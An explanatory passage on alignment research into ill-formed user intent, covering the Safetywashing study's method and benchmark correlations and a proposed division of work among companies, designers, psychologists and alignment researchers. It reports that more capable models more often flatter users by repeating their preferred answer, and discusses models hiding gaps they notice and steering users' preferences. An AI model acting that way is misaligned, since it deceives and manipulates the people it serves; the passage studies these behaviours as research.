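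According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, tools that help people think were limited mainly by model quality two years earlier, but are now increasingly limited by a lack of development effort. As AI takes over more of that development, knowing whether the tools work may become harder than building them. Forethought asks what makes an explanation clarifying rather than just satisfying, and warns that training tools on what people find helpful could make them merely persuasive.

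This is close to the problem of false satisfaction, and faster software won't solve it, because a study that asks people about a decision a month later takes at least a month. Forethought recommends starting early on data collection that depends on people, because more AI labour may not speed it up much.

### Would better models solve the problem anyway?

If a problem disappears as models become more capable, alignment researchers have less reason to work on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether this was true of common safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

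1. Collect many models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Combine each model's scores into one capability score, using the weights that best capture how the models differ. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Check whether models with higher capability scores also rank higher on a safety benchmark.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both tests, except that first and second swap places, and so do fourth and fifth. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. If the order were completely reversed, the correlation would be −100%.

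The table shows some of the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---:|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Users' votes between two answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Conduct in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
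| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The average correlation between tests of general ability was 67.5%. The two benchmarks that measured what people prefer, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, therefore looked much like tests of ability. But more capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. These models were from 2024, and developers may have changed that relationship since.

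Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of what a model knows are more likely to track capability than tests of how it tends to behave, although they warn against assuming this without measurements. If they are right, more capable models should be better at noticing a gap in a request, but not necessarily at telling the user about it. Dai and colleagues didn't measure noticing and telling separately in their tests.

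A correlation doesn't show that capability causes the change, because companies with the most capable models may also do more safety training. Ren and colleagues partly address this by looking at base models, which haven't had the further training that produces a chat assistant. Flattery also got worse with capability in base models, with a correlation of −65.6%.

The choice of measure can also change the result. When Ren and colleagues studied whether a chat model's confidence matched its accuracy, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had 20.1%. Anyone testing whether models disclose the choices they make should try more than one measure.

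A broad definition of alignment could make safetywashing easier, since a company could present better clarifying questions as progress on safety. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment work may give people a false sense of security. For example, a charity might trust an agent with its bank account too soon because the agent asks thoughtful questions.

### Who should do what

Ill-formed intent involves several jobs that need different skills, and alignment researchers aren't the best people for all of them.

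| Job | Who should lead | What alignment researchers can add |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Model-training teams at AI companies | Tests of whether models hide gaps they have noticed |
| Interfaces | Product designers | Ways to make models mark their own choices |
| Long-term regret | Psychologists and interface researchers | Ways to use the results in training |
| Limits on influence | Alignment researchers and independent testers | Methods for detecting and limiting steering |
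| Inconsistent principals | The groups themselves, with experts on collective decisions | Training that makes agents report conflicts |

Companies should lead the work on clarifying questions because they have the conversation data, can retrain the models and benefit when customers waste less time. Designers are better placed to test previews and side-by-side options, which they can often do without changing the model.

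Research on long-term regret needs outside funding because companies have little reason to look for disappointment among satisfied customers. Psychologists know how to design follow-up studies, but they need companies to give them access to users. For recommendation systems, Forethought suggests asking people to rate content a few days later and occasionally interviewing them in more depth. It warns that people may struggle to judge what was worthwhile, and that developers may not attract enough users to supply the data for a good system until they already have one.

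Limits on influence most deserve alignment researchers' time. Customers often don't notice influence, so market pressure to limit it is weak. Carroll and colleagues found faults in all eight objectives they considered, even assuming perfect information about how preferences change. Someone also has to find out why a model chose particular facts, which means studying its training and perhaps its internal activity. But companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own models. Forethought has proposed public tests for comparing how well AI systems avoid bias, flattery and manipulation. Independent organisations could run such tests for much less than it costs to build a leading model.

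The charity's board doesn't need alignment research to break its three-way tie, because its members can choose a rule themselves, with advice from people who study voting.

Conflicts between governments or large sections of the public are harder, because there may be no rule that all sides accept. Forethought suggests that developers work out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept from an AI and try to get their agreement. Politicians and the public would have to negotiate the terms, but alignment researchers could help check whether a model follows them.
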